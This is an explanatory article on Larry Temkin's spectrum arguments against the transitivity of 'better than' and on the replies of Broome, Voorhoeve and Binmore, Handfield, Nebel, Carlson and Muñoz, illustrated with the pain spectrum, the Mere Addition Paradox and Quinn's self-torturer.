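# Defenses of the Transitivity of "Better Than" Against Larry Temkin

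## What is Temkin's argument against transitivity?

The transitivity of "better than" is the principle that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B, in turn, is better than C. "Better" here means better all things considered, so a car that is cheaper than another but less comfortable counts as better only if it is better overall. Most philosophers and economists treat transitivity as an axiom, and the philosopher John Broome holds that it follows from the meaning of "better than". Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher at Rutgers University, has argued since 1987 that the principle may be false. His best-known case is a spectrum argument, which uses a sequence in which each item seems better than the next, yet the last seems better than the first.

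Temkin and his critics usually speak of "intransitive" betterness, which overstates his claim a little. Erik Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that if a relation is strictly intransitive and holds between A and B and between B and C, it never holds between A and C ("is the mother of" is an example). Temkin claims only that betterness sometimes fails to carry over from A to C. He also keeps asymmetry, the principle that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. Transitivity and asymmetry together guarantee acyclicity, which means that no sequence of items, each better than the next, ends in an item better than the first.

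### What depends on transitivity

Many everyday choices rely on transitivity. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, an article that condenses parts of his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, describes a buyer choosing among seven cars. The buyer drives two, drops the worse, and tries a third against the winner, continuing until one car is left after six comparisons. But dropping B because it lost to A makes sense only if no later car can be worse than B and yet better than A. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Buyers will then choose whichever car they test last. They end up with C if they start with A and B, with A if they start with B and C, and with B if they start with A and C.

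Betterness also has to be transitive if better outcomes are to get higher numbers, because "is a higher number than" is transitive. Expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible results, includes transitivity as one of its axioms. Game theory, decision theory and much of modern economics build on that theory, so Temkin thinks giving up transitivity would force a drastic revision of what counts as practical rationality.

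### The pain spectrum

Temkin likes to begin by asking an audience two questions. Suppose you, or someone you love, must have either a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly weaker pain for two, three or five times as long. Which would be better? By his estimate, over 95 per cent of people pick the shorter, slightly stronger pain. He does not specify the pain's intensity or length, and he thinks he does not need to, because the answer seems right for any intensity and any length.

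The other question concerns two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month throughout and, at some point, two years of the most excruciating torture imaginable. The torture leaves no lasting damage, and a pill then removes the memory of it. The other life has sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. Again, nearly everyone agrees that the life without torture is better, however long the two lives go on.

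The problem arises when a series of lives, the pain spectrum, connects the two cases. Its members are e1, e2, e3 and so on to ez. Every life in it includes fifteen mosquito bites a month, and e1 adds two years of torture. In the version in Temkin's *Reply to Persson* (2014), e2 adds four years of pain almost as bad, e3 adds eight years of pain almost as bad as that, and so on. By ez, the added pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month for most of an enormously long life.

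Suppose, for illustration, that each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration. After forty-four steps, the pain has less than a hundredth of its original intensity and lasts about 35 trillion years. The product of intensity and duration rises by 80 per cent at each step, so it ends up more than a hundred billion times what it was in e1.

The answer to the opening question applies to each pair of neighbours, so life e1 is better than e2, e2 is better than e3, and so on. By transitivity, e1 is better than e3. Since e3 is better than e4, e1 is also better than e4, and repeating this step eventually shows that e1 is better than ez. In other words, two years of torture would be better than one more mosquito bite a month. But the answer to the other question was that ez is better than e1, and by asymmetry they cannot both be true.

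Transitivity is defined over three items, but the definition also applies to a spectrum of dozens. If e1 is better than e2 but not better than ez, then somewhere in the series e1 is better than one life, ek, but not better than the next, ek+1. Since ek is better than ek+1, the three lives e1, ek and ek+1 violate transitivity.

### The two Standard Views

Temkin traces the two answers to two general principles. On the First Standard View, a shorter, more intense pain is generally better than a longer, less intense one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration large enough. More broadly, a large gain in number can outweigh a small loss in quality. On the Second Standard View, a pain that seriously damages a life is generally worse than a much weaker pain of virtually any duration that barely affects it. In such cases, no gain in number makes up for the difference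 in quality.

These two claims and transitivity cannot all be true, given asymmetry and a series like the pain spectrum, but any two of the three can be true together.

The philosopher Oscar Horta suggested that the two Standard Views contradict each other even without transitivity. Temkin's *Reply to Horta* (2014) denies this. The First Standard View covers only pains of nearly the same intensity and the Second only pains of very different intensity, so the two never imply opposite verdicts about the same pair of lives. Similarly, John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, while John does not love Tim, and nobody finds this paradoxical because nobody expects love to be transitive. This seems a fair answer to the charge of contradiction. Some pairs, such as torture and a pain half as strong, may then fall under neither view, but Temkin's argument doesn't depend on how those pairs compare.

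### Many people instead of one long life

Temkin's readers have pointed out that a life of trillions of years is a strange thing to have intuitions about. He responds that the same argument works with many people who all live at the same time. Richard Kraut's 2012 review of *Rethinking the Good* describes one of the book's examples. Ten people have a "level eight" depression, which makes them very seriously depressed six days a week on average. That seems better than fifty people, or if necessary two thousand, having a slightly milder depression five days a week. The numbers grow as the severity falls, until an enormous population feels rather down once a month, which no longer seems worse than the ten severe cases.

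Another version starts with one death and ends with vast numbers of mild headaches. *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (Norcross 1997) takes its subtitle from this comparison. One death seems better than a great many people losing their sight, which seems better than far more people losing a hand, and so on down to the headaches. Yet many people would deny that any number of headaches is worse than a death. Kraut reports that Temkin also extends the pattern beyond pain and illness to political freedom, with smaller and smaller losses of liberty for more and more people.

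Temkin also offers a possible everyday counterexample, from his own house. A fireplace for the den would cost $800, and a double-sided one that also warmed the study would cost $1,100. The double-sided fireplace seemed better than the single one, since it was worth the extra $300, and the single one seemed better than none. But no fireplace seemed better than the double-sided one, because $1,100 was too much for something he would seldom use. Kraut replies that Temkin did not know how often he would light the fire or how much he would enjoy it, and that this ignorance explains his cyclical judgments well enough. Kraut is surely right about this case, so Temkin's argument has to rest on the spectra, even though they are contrived.

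### Temkin's diagnosis

Temkin also has an explanation of how transitivity could fail, which is that people have two different pictures of what makes an outcome good.

On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome itself. An observer could in principle score outcomes A, B and C by looking at each one alone, and then compare the scores. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's, so transitivity holds. This reasoning depends on the scores as well as the internal features. Ingmar Persson, another of Temkin's critics, has proposed a version of the view without numbers, on which betterness could be nontransitive. Temkin finds the proposal hard to understand, but he accepts that such a version may exist and says he would welcome it as further support.

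On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors count in judging an outcome, and how much, can depend on what it is compared with. When people compare e1 with e2, they more or less multiply intensity by duration. When they compare e1 with ez, they instead consider what the pain does to a life. So A can be better than B on all the factors that matter between those two, and B better than C on all the factors that matter between them, while C is better than A on the factors that matter between A and C. "Better than" is still asymmetric, because comparing A with B involves the same factors as comparing B with A.

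In a July 2022 interview with Ben Yeoh for the podcast *Then Do Better*, Temkin used an analogy to explain why mild pains might not add up. Enough straw piled on a camel will break its back, but if someone blows each straw away before the next one lands, the back never breaks. He thinks mosquito bites spread over a lifetime are similar, since each itch has gone before the next arrives. The analogy makes the Second Standard View more attractive, but it fits poorly with the lower end of the spectrum, where very mild pains must add up if each life is to be better than the next. Temkin can reply that the Essentially Comparative View allows duration to count fully when comparing two mild pains and hardly at all when comparing a mild pain with torture. Someone who already doubts that view will think this reply only restates the puzzle.

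Temkin also finds separate support in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. Suppose that in outcome B, the present one, ten billion people live at a welfare level of 1,000. In A, they rise to 1,100 and ten billion new people exist at 800. In C, the original people fall to 800 and the same new people exist at 1,100. What Temkin calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View holds that one should make people who exist regardless of the choice as well off as possible, but need only avoid leaving people whose existence depends on the choice worse off than they could have been. Starting from B, this view ranks A above B and B above C. Yet when A and C are compared directly, they are equally good, since they contain the same people with the welfare levels swapped.

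Horta worries that, in cases of this sort, such principles may determine what we ought to do but not which outcome is better. Temkin accepts this about several principles closely related to his own. His concession does not affect the pain spectrum, where the same person exists throughout.

### From refutation to impossibility result

Temkin's doubt about transitivity predates the spectrum argument. It began in 1977, when he was a graduate student, with Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Parfit compared three populations: A, which has a very high quality of life; A+, which is A plus some extra people whose lives are worse but still worth living; and B, in which everyone in A+ has the same quality of life, below that in A. He gave reasons to think that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ is not worse than A. By transitivity, the first two judgements imply that A is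 better than A+, which contradicts the third, so Parfit concluded that one of the three must be rejected. Temkin wondered whether to reject transitivity instead. He told *Then Do Better* that he took the idea to Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and Parfit, and that all three said it could not be right. He published it ten years later in *Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox* (Temkin 1987).

Stuart Rachels was the first to use a spectrum to argue against transitivity, in an unpublished Oxford thesis of 1993. Carlson notes that Roy Harrod described roughly similar cases in 1936 but did not conclude that transitivity fails. Rachels's example, published in Rachels (1998), begins with one year of excruciating agony. Each of twenty-five steps makes the pain slightly weaker and a hundred times longer, so the last outcome is 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. Temkin's 1996 paper, "A Continuum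 Argument for Intransitivity", used a spectrum from torture to a hangnail and, as Theron Pummer points out, rested on Rachels's example. Temkin's book followed in 2012.

For many years Temkin took all this to show that betterness is not transitive. By 2014 he had withdrawn that conclusion, writing that "my earlier claims were too strong, and hence misleading". He now thought he had a set of impossibility arguments, each proving that several attractive claims cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. He compared himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls in the air, who lets one drop, cannot bear to lose it, catches it and lets another go, until he is back at the first.

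In 2022 Temkin sounded closer to his old position. He told *Then Do Better* that there is "very powerful reason" to think some axioms of expected utility theory are untrue, and that there is no reason to expect transitivity when the relevant factors vary from one comparison to another. He still said only that betterness might not be transitive. He was speaking in a long conversation and did not retract the 2014 argument.

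A defender of transitivity can reply in several ways. One is to deny a judgement about neighbours, and hold that at some point along the spectrum the slightly weaker and much longer pain is not worse. Another is to deny the judgement about the ends, as some total utilitarians do, and hold that enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Temkin objects that adding up harms and benefits in this way also implies that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent ones, and that enough licks of a lollipop, one per person, would outweigh an innocent person's years of agony. A defender can also deny that the premises conflict, perhaps because a pain that weakens by ever smaller steps need never become mild, or because "better" stands for a different relation in each comparison, so that transitivity does not apply. Anyone who finds none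 of these replies credible can accept the judgements and reject transitivity, as Rachels does.

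## Is "better than" transitive by its meaning?

If transitivity is part of what "better than" means, the pain spectrum must contain a false judgement, whether or not anyone can find it. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, holds that it is part of the meaning. He claims it is "a fact of logic" that every comparative is necessarily transitive, and "better than" is the comparative of "good", as "wetter than" is of "wet". On his view, people who say that A is wetter than B, B wetter than C and C wetter than A have either made a mistake or changed what they mean by "wetter" along the way.

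Preferences differ from betterness because "prefers" is a verb and a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists designed utility theory for preferences, where transitivity is a condition of rationality that people may fail to meet. Broome applies the same axioms to betterness, where he thinks transitivity cannot fail.

### Which judgement Broome gives up

Broome holds that if a set of plausible judgements forms a cycle, at least one of them is false. Garrett Cullity's review of Broome's *Weighing Lives* gives an example from population ethics. Many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad if the person's well-being falls within some wide range, say from 0 to 10. Suppose this means that the addition leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world of three people at level 10 is exactly as good as the same world with a fourth person at level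 10, and also exactly as good as the same world with that person at level 1. Broome accepts that "equally good" is transitive, so the two enlarged worlds would have to be equally good. But they cannot be, because the fourth person is better off at 10 than at 1. Broome concludes that such additions do not leave the world equally good, and he looks for another account of neutrality.

In the spectra, Broome gives up the judgement about how the two ends compare. His theory ranks outcomes for a fixed population by a weighted total of well-being, so enough headaches would be worse than a death. For populations of different sizes, it implies what Cullity calls the negative repugnant conclusion, that for any number of people suffering atrociously, some larger number of people just below the neutral level would be worse. Within a single life, Broome by default adds up well-being over time, which implies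 that enough mosquito bites would be worse than two years of torture. Cullity notes that Broome is less committed to this part of the theory.

Most people find these conclusions hard to believe. Broome (2004), in *Weighing Lives*, replies that we shouldn't trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers, even the best philosophers'. He compares moral intuition to the skill of early bridge builders, whose long experience of wood and stone let them judge a log by eye. That skill was no longer reliable when engineers began to span wide rivers with steel. The cables of a suspension bridge look too thin to hold it up, so engineers had to calculate. He argues that our moral intuitions likewise come from dealing with a few people at a time, so we need a theory for billions. We need one even more than engineers do, because a mistaken moral theory doesn't fail visibly, as a badly designed bridge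 does.

This is a good reason to doubt the judgement that no number of headaches could be worse than a death, but it is also a reason to doubt some of the judgements Broome keeps. Towards the end of the pain spectrum, people have to compare 17 trillion years of mild pain with 35 trillion years of slightly milder pain, and nobody has experience of that either. Broome can say that his theory supports those judgements, so he does not need intuition for them. But then his case depends on the theory, and someone who doubts that harms simply add up will want an argument for the theory from smaller cases.

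### Temkin's other sense of "better"

Temkin grants that "better than" has a sense in which it is transitive as a matter of logic or language. But he thinks it also has a sense that picks out an important normative relation, which need not be transitive. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) reports Temkin's suggestion that y is better than x in this sense if one would have most reason to prefer y to x. Following Parfit, Nebel calls this sense "reason-implying". Whether "better than" is transitive in this sense depends on how value is structured, not on grammar.

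This seems right, though limited. Even if Broome persuaded everyone to use "better" only for transitive relations, there would still seem to be most reason to prefer e1 to e2, e2 to e3 and so on, and most reason to prefer ez to e1. The puzzle would remain, and Broome himself does not think that preferences are transitive by logic.

But whether Broome's argument applies to the reason-implying sense depends on how that sense is worded. In Parfit's version, one outcome is better than another if we have stronger reasons to want it. "Stronger" is itself a comparative, so Broome's argument applies again if each outcome comes with its own reasons of fixed strength. Temkin's version mentions only reasons for preferring one member of a pair to the other, and those could change from pair to pair. His reply to Broome therefore relies on the Essentially Comparative View.

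### Do the outcomes stay the same?

If the relevant factors change with the comparison, perhaps the things compared change too. In *Vaulting Intuition* (2013), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve uses this idea to defend transitivity in the many-person spectrum. He begins with a moral view that would justify Temkin's judgements. On this view, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

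Voorhoeve's view is a compromise between two ways of weighing people's claims. Adding up claims respects the fact that each extra person matters as much as the last, but considering each person's position in turn makes it most important to help whoever has the most at stake. Voorhoeve allows claims to be added up as long as the result does not depart too far from this priority.

He applies it to three options: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. When a life is at stake, claims to avoid a considerable impairment are relevant, but claims to avoid a very slight one are not.

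| Options available | Right choice | Claims of the billions |
|---|---|---|
| The one, the 10,000 | The 10,000 | Not at stake |
| The 10,000, the billions | The billions | Relevant |
| The one, the billions | The one | Irrelevant |
| All three | The 10,000 | Irrelevant |

If these choices track which outcome is better, the first three rows look like a cycle. Saving the billions is better than saving the 10,000, which is better than saving the one, which is better than saving the billions. But the billions have relevant claims in the second row and irrelevant claims in the third, and on this view that difference is a reason for choosing differently. Voorhoeve, following Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), argues that we must therefore count two outcomes. The ranking, from best to worst, is then:

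1. saving the billions when their claims are relevant
2. saving the 10,000
3. saving the one
4. saving the billions when their claims are irrelevant

No outcome appears twice, so there is no longer a cycle. Transitivity also implies that the first outcome is better than the fourth. Nobody could choose between those two, because they belong to different sets of options. Voorhoeve thinks the comparison still makes sense, since it is better to satisfy relevant claims than irrelevant ones.

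Temkin anticipated this move. He says that if we divide outcomes so finely, we show that transitivity "fails to apply" to the alternatives we started with, not that the original relation is transitive. We also lose what makes the principle useful to the car buyer, who compares fixed alternatives two at a time.

Voorhoeve answers that transitivity applies once we describe the outcomes properly, and that Temkin exaggerates the resulting loss of convenience. Suppose we can help only one group in a long spectrum, and that claims are relevant up to the ninth group and irrelevant after it. Given the whole set of options, helping each group from the second to the ninth is better than helping the one before it, and helping the first is better than helping any group from the tenth on. Pairwise comparison therefore identifies helping the ninth group as best. Voorhoeve also thinks there is a more important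 reason than convenience to want transitivity. Without it, every option could be worse than some other, and a person who refuses to choose a worse option could not choose anything.

Voorhoeve divides an outcome only where the difference is a ground for choice on the moral view itself. Without this limit, the method could make transitivity too easy to save, because we could remove any cycle by giving an outcome a new name each time it appears. The limit also restricts the defence's reach. The defence works for the 10,000 and the billions because different people's claims compete, but the pain spectrum involves only one person, so there is no one to whom the mosquito bites could be unfair. Voorhoeve does not try to extend relevant claims to that case and argues instead that our judgements about it are unreliable.

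One can also accept all of the choices without dividing outcomes. Frances Kamm suggests that saving the billions would be disrespectful to the person facing death, who has so much more to lose. If so, saving the billions might be wrong even if it had the better outcome, and a cycle in what we ought to choose would not be a cycle in betterness.

### Keeping the options fixed

Toby Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* (2016) objects that Voorhoeve's method begs the question against Temkin, because building the available options into the outcome turns a comparative feature into an internal one. Handfield instead leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes "better than" relative to a set of options. Transitivity then requires only that the ranking be transitive within each set. Temkin's examples do not violate this requirement, because each judgement in them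 is relative to a different pair of options.

So Temkin has to make the stronger demand that transitivity hold across sets of options, so that if A is better than B in one choice and B is better than C in another, A must be better than C in a third. Handfield replies that anyone who wants this should also want asymmetry to hold across sets, and Temkin's view may violate that requirement. In a version of the Mere Addition Paradox, A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A when only the two options being compared are available. If all three are available and A is best, it is better than A+, which reverses the third verdict. If B is best, it is better than A, which reverses the first, and if A+ is best, it is better than B, which reverses the second. Temkin could still say that none of the three is best.

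Handfield also shows that betterness could be transitive even if outcomes had no internal scores. He invents a relation, "more fleepish than", which holds when one thing is at least two inches taller than another. A 74-inch object is more fleepish than a 72-inch one, which is more fleepish than a 70-inch one, and the 74-inch object is also more fleepish than the 70-inch one. The relation is transitive, but it assigns no degree of fleepishness to anything, and it doesn't rank a 71-inch object against a 72-inch one. So denying that outcomes have a fixed degree of goodness is not enough to show that betterness is nontransitive. Temkin still needs the spectra to show that, and Handfield's fixed sets leave open what happens when someone faces a whole spectrum at once.

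### Nebel's mixed lives

Jacob Nebel's argument also applies to that choice, and it does not assume that "better than" is transitive by its meaning. He takes a spectrum of pains and adds three years of ecstasy to every life in it. Life A also contains one year of excruciating agony, B two years of slightly weaker pain, C four years of still weaker pain, and so on to Z, where the pain is mild but lasts 2<sup>25</sup> years, or about 34 million. The lives are otherwise neutral. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet A seems worse than Z.

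Nebel chooses the three years of ecstasy so that A is neutral overall, neither good nor bad. Readers who think it takes more ecstasy to make up for a year of agony can add more. But some later life, perhaps D, is surely bad. He then uses what he calls the badness principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad.

D is bad and E is worse than D, so E is bad. F is worse than E, so F is bad too, and eventually so is Z. But A is worse than Z, so A is bad, which contradicts the assumption that A is neutral. The argument never infers that one life is worse than another because of a third life between them, so it does not use transitivity. In general, if a cycle contains one bad thing, everything in it is bad. Erik Carlson had made the same observation in 2013.

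The Victorian writer Edmund Gurney held that no amount of pleasure can make up for sufficiently intense agony. If he is right, A is bad after all. But Z contains only mild discomfort, and enough pleasure would surely make it good, so the cycle still contains both bad lives and lives that are not bad.

Nebel thinks his most compelling version combines both kinds of trade-off. It starts with a life containing a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step the pain becomes slightly weaker and lasts twice as long, while the pleasure becomes slightly stronger and lasts half as long. The last life has three years of ecstasy and 34 million years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things much worse, but the judgements behind Temkin's argument imply that the first life is bad and the last is good. Someone who accepts the cycle must reject the badness principle (or its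 counterpart, that whatever is better than something good is good) or say that none of these lives is good or bad. Nebel thinks the second option leads to the view that nothing is good or bad, because similar cycles could include almost anything of value.

Temkin seems willing to reject the kind of principle Nebel uses. He accepts that anyone taller than a tall person is tall, but denies that any head hairier than a hairy head is hairy. His example begins with a head that hair covers evenly. Each change makes the covering slightly less even but adds a great many hairs, which seems to make the head hairier. After enough changes, the head has a bald spot six inches across, and Temkin would call it bald however much hair surrounds the spot. He concludes that "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. Goodness, like hairiness, has more than one dimension, so a thing might be better than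 something good without being good.

Nebel does not believe this about hair. If extra hairs can make up for a slightly larger bald spot when we ask which head is hairier, he sees no reason why they should count for nothing when we ask whether a head is hairy. If we stipulated that nobody with a bald spot above a certain size is hairy, "hairier than" would not be the comparative of "hairy" in that sense, just as "odder than" is not the comparative of "odd" in arithmetic.

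A cyclist could also object that the badness principle is itself a case of transitivity. Broome holds that there is nothing more to goodness than betterness, so calling a thing good means that it is better than some obvious standard. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. If "bad" similarly means "worse than the standard", then the badness principle is the claim that when y is worse than x and x is worse than the standard, y is worse than the standard, which anyone who rejects transitivity can reject.

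Nebel needs other support for his principles, and he gives two arguments. The first uses a theory of comparatives on which x is worse than y if, relative to some comparison class, x counts as bad and y does not. Suppose that x is bad, y is worse than x, and y is not bad. The theory then implies that x is also worse than y, which contradicts asymmetry, a principle Temkin accepts. But Temkin may reject the theory. The second argument starts from Temkin's own account of "better". If y could be better than a good thing x without being good, it could be true that you ought to want x and ought to prefer y to x, but false that you ought to want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could even want x and prefer y to x without wanting y.

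This is a stronger objection to Temkin than Broome's argument, because it applies to the relation that Temkin says he cares about. He could still answer that what we have reason to want also depends on the alternatives, and that our standard for "good" shifts as we move along the spectrum. Nebel responds by fixing the standard. He asks us to imagine deciding whether to create a person, with all the lives in the mixed spectrum as possibilities. From this one neutral standpoint, each life still seems worse than the one before, yet the last still seems good and the first bad. Temkin might reject one of the comparisons between neighbouring lives here, but then it is hard to see why he should keep it in the original argument.

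### Context or complexity?

Temkin and most of his critics assume that "better than" is transitive if the value of each outcome stays the same in every comparison. Daniel Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* (2022) that transitivity can still fail if value has several dimensions, because some ways of combining them produce cycles.

His simplest case is a group of three people who must all have the same snack. Apples are worth 10 to Alan, 0 to Betty and 1 to Chico. Bananas are worth 5, 2 and 0 to them, and cherries 0, 1 and 2. Suppose one outcome is better than another if it is better for most people. Then apples are better than bananas (for Alan and Chico), bananas are better than cherries (for Alan and Betty), and cherries are better than apples (for Betty and Chico). Adding up the values instead would give apples 11, bananas 7 and cherries 3, so there would be no cycle.

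Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values, since it ignores how much better one thing is than another, but he thinks a more plausible rule fits the spectra. When two populations are close in average quality of life, the one with more total well-being is better, and when they are very far apart in quality, the one with the higher quality is better. Temkin had complained that nobody had sketched how betterness could be nontransitive on an Internal Aspects View. This rule is such a sketch, because each population's average quality and total well-being stay the same in every comparison.

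Muñoz's model is Handfield's relation "more ertnog than", which also bears on Broome's view. If two things differ in height by at least two inches, the taller is more ertnog; otherwise the heavier is. Let A be 11 inches tall and weigh 5 pounds, B be 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C be 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, B than C, and C than A, so the relation is not transitive, even though the phrase has the form of a comparative. Broome could reply that it is not a real comparative, because there is no property of being ertnog that things have more or less of. That is fair, but it means that the form of the words "better than" does not settle whether the relation is transitive. We also have to know that goodness is a property of the right kind, which Temkin doubts.

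Muñoz leaves open whether any rule that produces cycles is the right one for value. He also asks whether it matters if a cycle comes from context or from complexity. Broome holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they agree about which things are at least as good as which others. On that view, the two explanations would differ only in notation, but Muñoz suspects that they differ in substance. He thinks that even when an enormous population of poor lives is worse than a small population of excellent ones, its great quantity of well-being still makes it good in one way.

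## Does the argument rest on a fallacy or on unreliable judgements?

A defender of transitivity can look for a fault in the spectrum argument itself rather than appeal to the meaning of "better than". Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore have tried this twice. They first objected that the premises do not lead to a cycle, and later argued that people judge such cases by a shortcut that can mislead them.

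### The Zeno objection

Temkin and Rachels support their spectra with three general claims, which Carlson sets out roughly as follows:

1. Any pain, however intense and long, is better than one that is only a little weaker but lasts much longer.
2. There is a range of distinguishable pains from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

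In *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003) object that someone's preferences can satisfy all these assumptions and still be transitive. The assumptions guarantee a further step down from any pain, but they do not fix the size of the step. If the steps shrink fast enough, the series goes on forever without reaching mild discomfort. Similarly, in Zeno's paradox, Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. Whenever he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, so he is still behind after any finite number of stages.

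A simple model, which is not Voorhoeve and Binmore's own, illustrates the point. Suppose that a pain of intensity i lasting d years has a badness of i × d/(d + 1). Each extra year then makes the pain worse, but by less than the year before, and the badness approaches i without reaching it.

| Intensity | Duration | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (torture) | 2 years | 66.7 |
| 90 | 4 years | 72.0 |
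| 80 | 10 years | 72.7 |
| 75 | 100 years | 74.3 |
| 70 | any | below 70 |

All three claims hold here. Because the badness of a pain is always below its intensity, there is always a slightly weaker pain that would be worse if it lasted long enough. A discomfort of intensity 1 scores less than 1 however long it lasts, so it is never as bad as two years of torture. The ranking is transitive because every pain has a single score. A series that starts with two years of torture and gets worse at each step cannot include a pain of intensity 66, since the torture already scores more than 66 and such a pain never does. Extra time can outweigh a drop in intensity only if the drop is smaller than i/(d + 1), which is 33 points for two years of torture and about 0.7 for a century at intensity 75.

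### Carlson's repair

Carlson replies that claim 1 is ambiguous. It may mean that for every pain there is some small drop in intensity that a longer duration can outweigh, though its size may vary from pain to pain. Or it may mean that there is one size of drop that a longer duration can outweigh for every pain. The two readings differ in the same way as "for every number there is a larger one", which is true, and "one number is larger than all numbers", which is false.

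On the fixed-drop reading, the argument is valid. If lowering the intensity by one point can always give a worse pain, ninety-nine steps lead from intensity 100 to intensity 1, and each pain is worse than the one before, yet the last is better than the first. Carlson thinks the fixed-drop claim is as plausible as the logically weaker one. He also finds slight evidence that Temkin had it in mind, because Temkin describes the intensity as falling "slowly, but steadily".

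The model above violates the fixed-drop claim. For a drop of one point, ninety-nine years at intensity 100 are a counterexample, because they score exactly 99 and a pain of intensity 99 never reaches that score, however long it lasts. For a drop of a tenth of a point, 999 years at intensity 100 are enough, and some duration is long enough for any fixed drop, however small. So a defender who relies on this model must make a claim that few people will believe, namely that ninety-nine years of torture are worse than a million years of torture that is one per cent milder.

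The model also contradicts ordinary judgements about neighbouring pains once someone specifies a series. If each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration, the first four pains score 66.7, 72, 72 and 68.6, so the third is no worse than the second, and the fourth is better than the third. This position is coherent, but it amounts to denying the First Standard View, and a defender who takes it is no longer accusing Temkin of a fallacy.

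Carlson has another reply, which works even on the weaker reading. The steps can shrink forever only if people can distinguish infinitely many intensities, which they probably can't. If there are finitely many levels, there is a smallest gap between them, and a series that goes down one level at a time must reach the bottom. Temkin can also point to a particular series instead of relying on general claims. He wrote in 1996 that he found some version of the counterexample "almost undeniable".

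Carlson's case against the Zeno objection is convincing. It leaves open whether the judgements in the repaired argument are true, as he says himself.

### Similarity-based decision-making

The later defence, Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (2006), concerns how people make these judgements. It draws on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. In similarity-based decision-making, people compare two options by ignoring any respect in which they are nearly alike and deciding on the rest.

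Rubinstein describes a three-stage procedure. The person first checks whether one option is better in every respect, and if so chooses it. Otherwise, if the options are similar in one respect only, the person ignores that respect and decides by the other. If neither stage settles the matter, the person uses some further rule.

Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from Tversky to show how this produces a cycle. An employer compares three job applicants and treats a difference of one point or less as negligible. When the first two stages don't decide between two applicants, the employer prefers the more intelligent one.

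| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

Applicants x and y are similar in intelligence, so the employer goes by experience and prefers x. For the same reason, the employer prefers y to z. But x and z differ by two points in intelligence and four in experience. Neither difference is negligible, so the employer goes by intelligence and prefers z. An employer who added up the scores would rank x first with 8, then y with 7 and z with 6.

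Tversky got people to make cyclical choices of this kind in experiments. He offered them a chain of options, each slightly better than the last in the most important respect but much worse in another. People ignored the small improvement when they compared neighbouring options, but when they compared the first option with the last, the total improvement was large enough to decide their choice. The pain spectrum has the same structure, since each pain is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts much longer.

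The shortcut is often sensible, because it spares people the hard work of weighing one kind of thing against another and its weakness causes no trouble in most situations. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue only that it is a mistake to use it where it leads to cycles and a better method is available with reasonable effort. Tversky's subjects seem to have agreed, since they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere when they learned that their choices formed a cycle. But people may not know where the mistake was, and may still feel drawn to the same choices again.

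### The self-torturer

Voorhoeve and Binmore apply this diagnosis to a 1990 puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a machine that gives her a constant electric current, which she controls with a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. Quinn supposes that she feels no difference between neighbouring notches. Going one notch further therefore always seems reasonable, yet at the top she is in such pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

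Quinn's version of the story contradicts itself. If notch 0 is painless and every notch feels the same as the one before, notch 1,000 is painless too. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice should think of each notch as giving her some chance of feeling each of several levels of discomfort. At notch 10 she might have an 18 per cent chance of feeling slight discomfort at any given time, and at notch 11 a 19 per cent chance. She would then decide whether $10,000 is enough to make up for the extra percentage point.

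This way of describing pain also weakens Carlson's point about finitely many intensities. Alice may be able to feel only a few levels of pain, but the chance of feeling each one can change by any amount, so her expected pain could still change in ever smaller steps. This does not affect the fixed-drop version of the argument.

In Carlson's 1996 revision of the puzzle, Alice admits that each notch may hurt slightly more but thinks the money outweighs the extra pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that she is treating neighbouring pains as similar and so never really weighs the pain against the money. They advise her to compare each notch with a distant baseline instead, by asking how much money at notch 0 would be as good as moving to that notch. If she would need $60,000 to give up a move to notch 11, but would pay $50,000 to avoid a move to notch 749, then notch 11 is better than notch 749.

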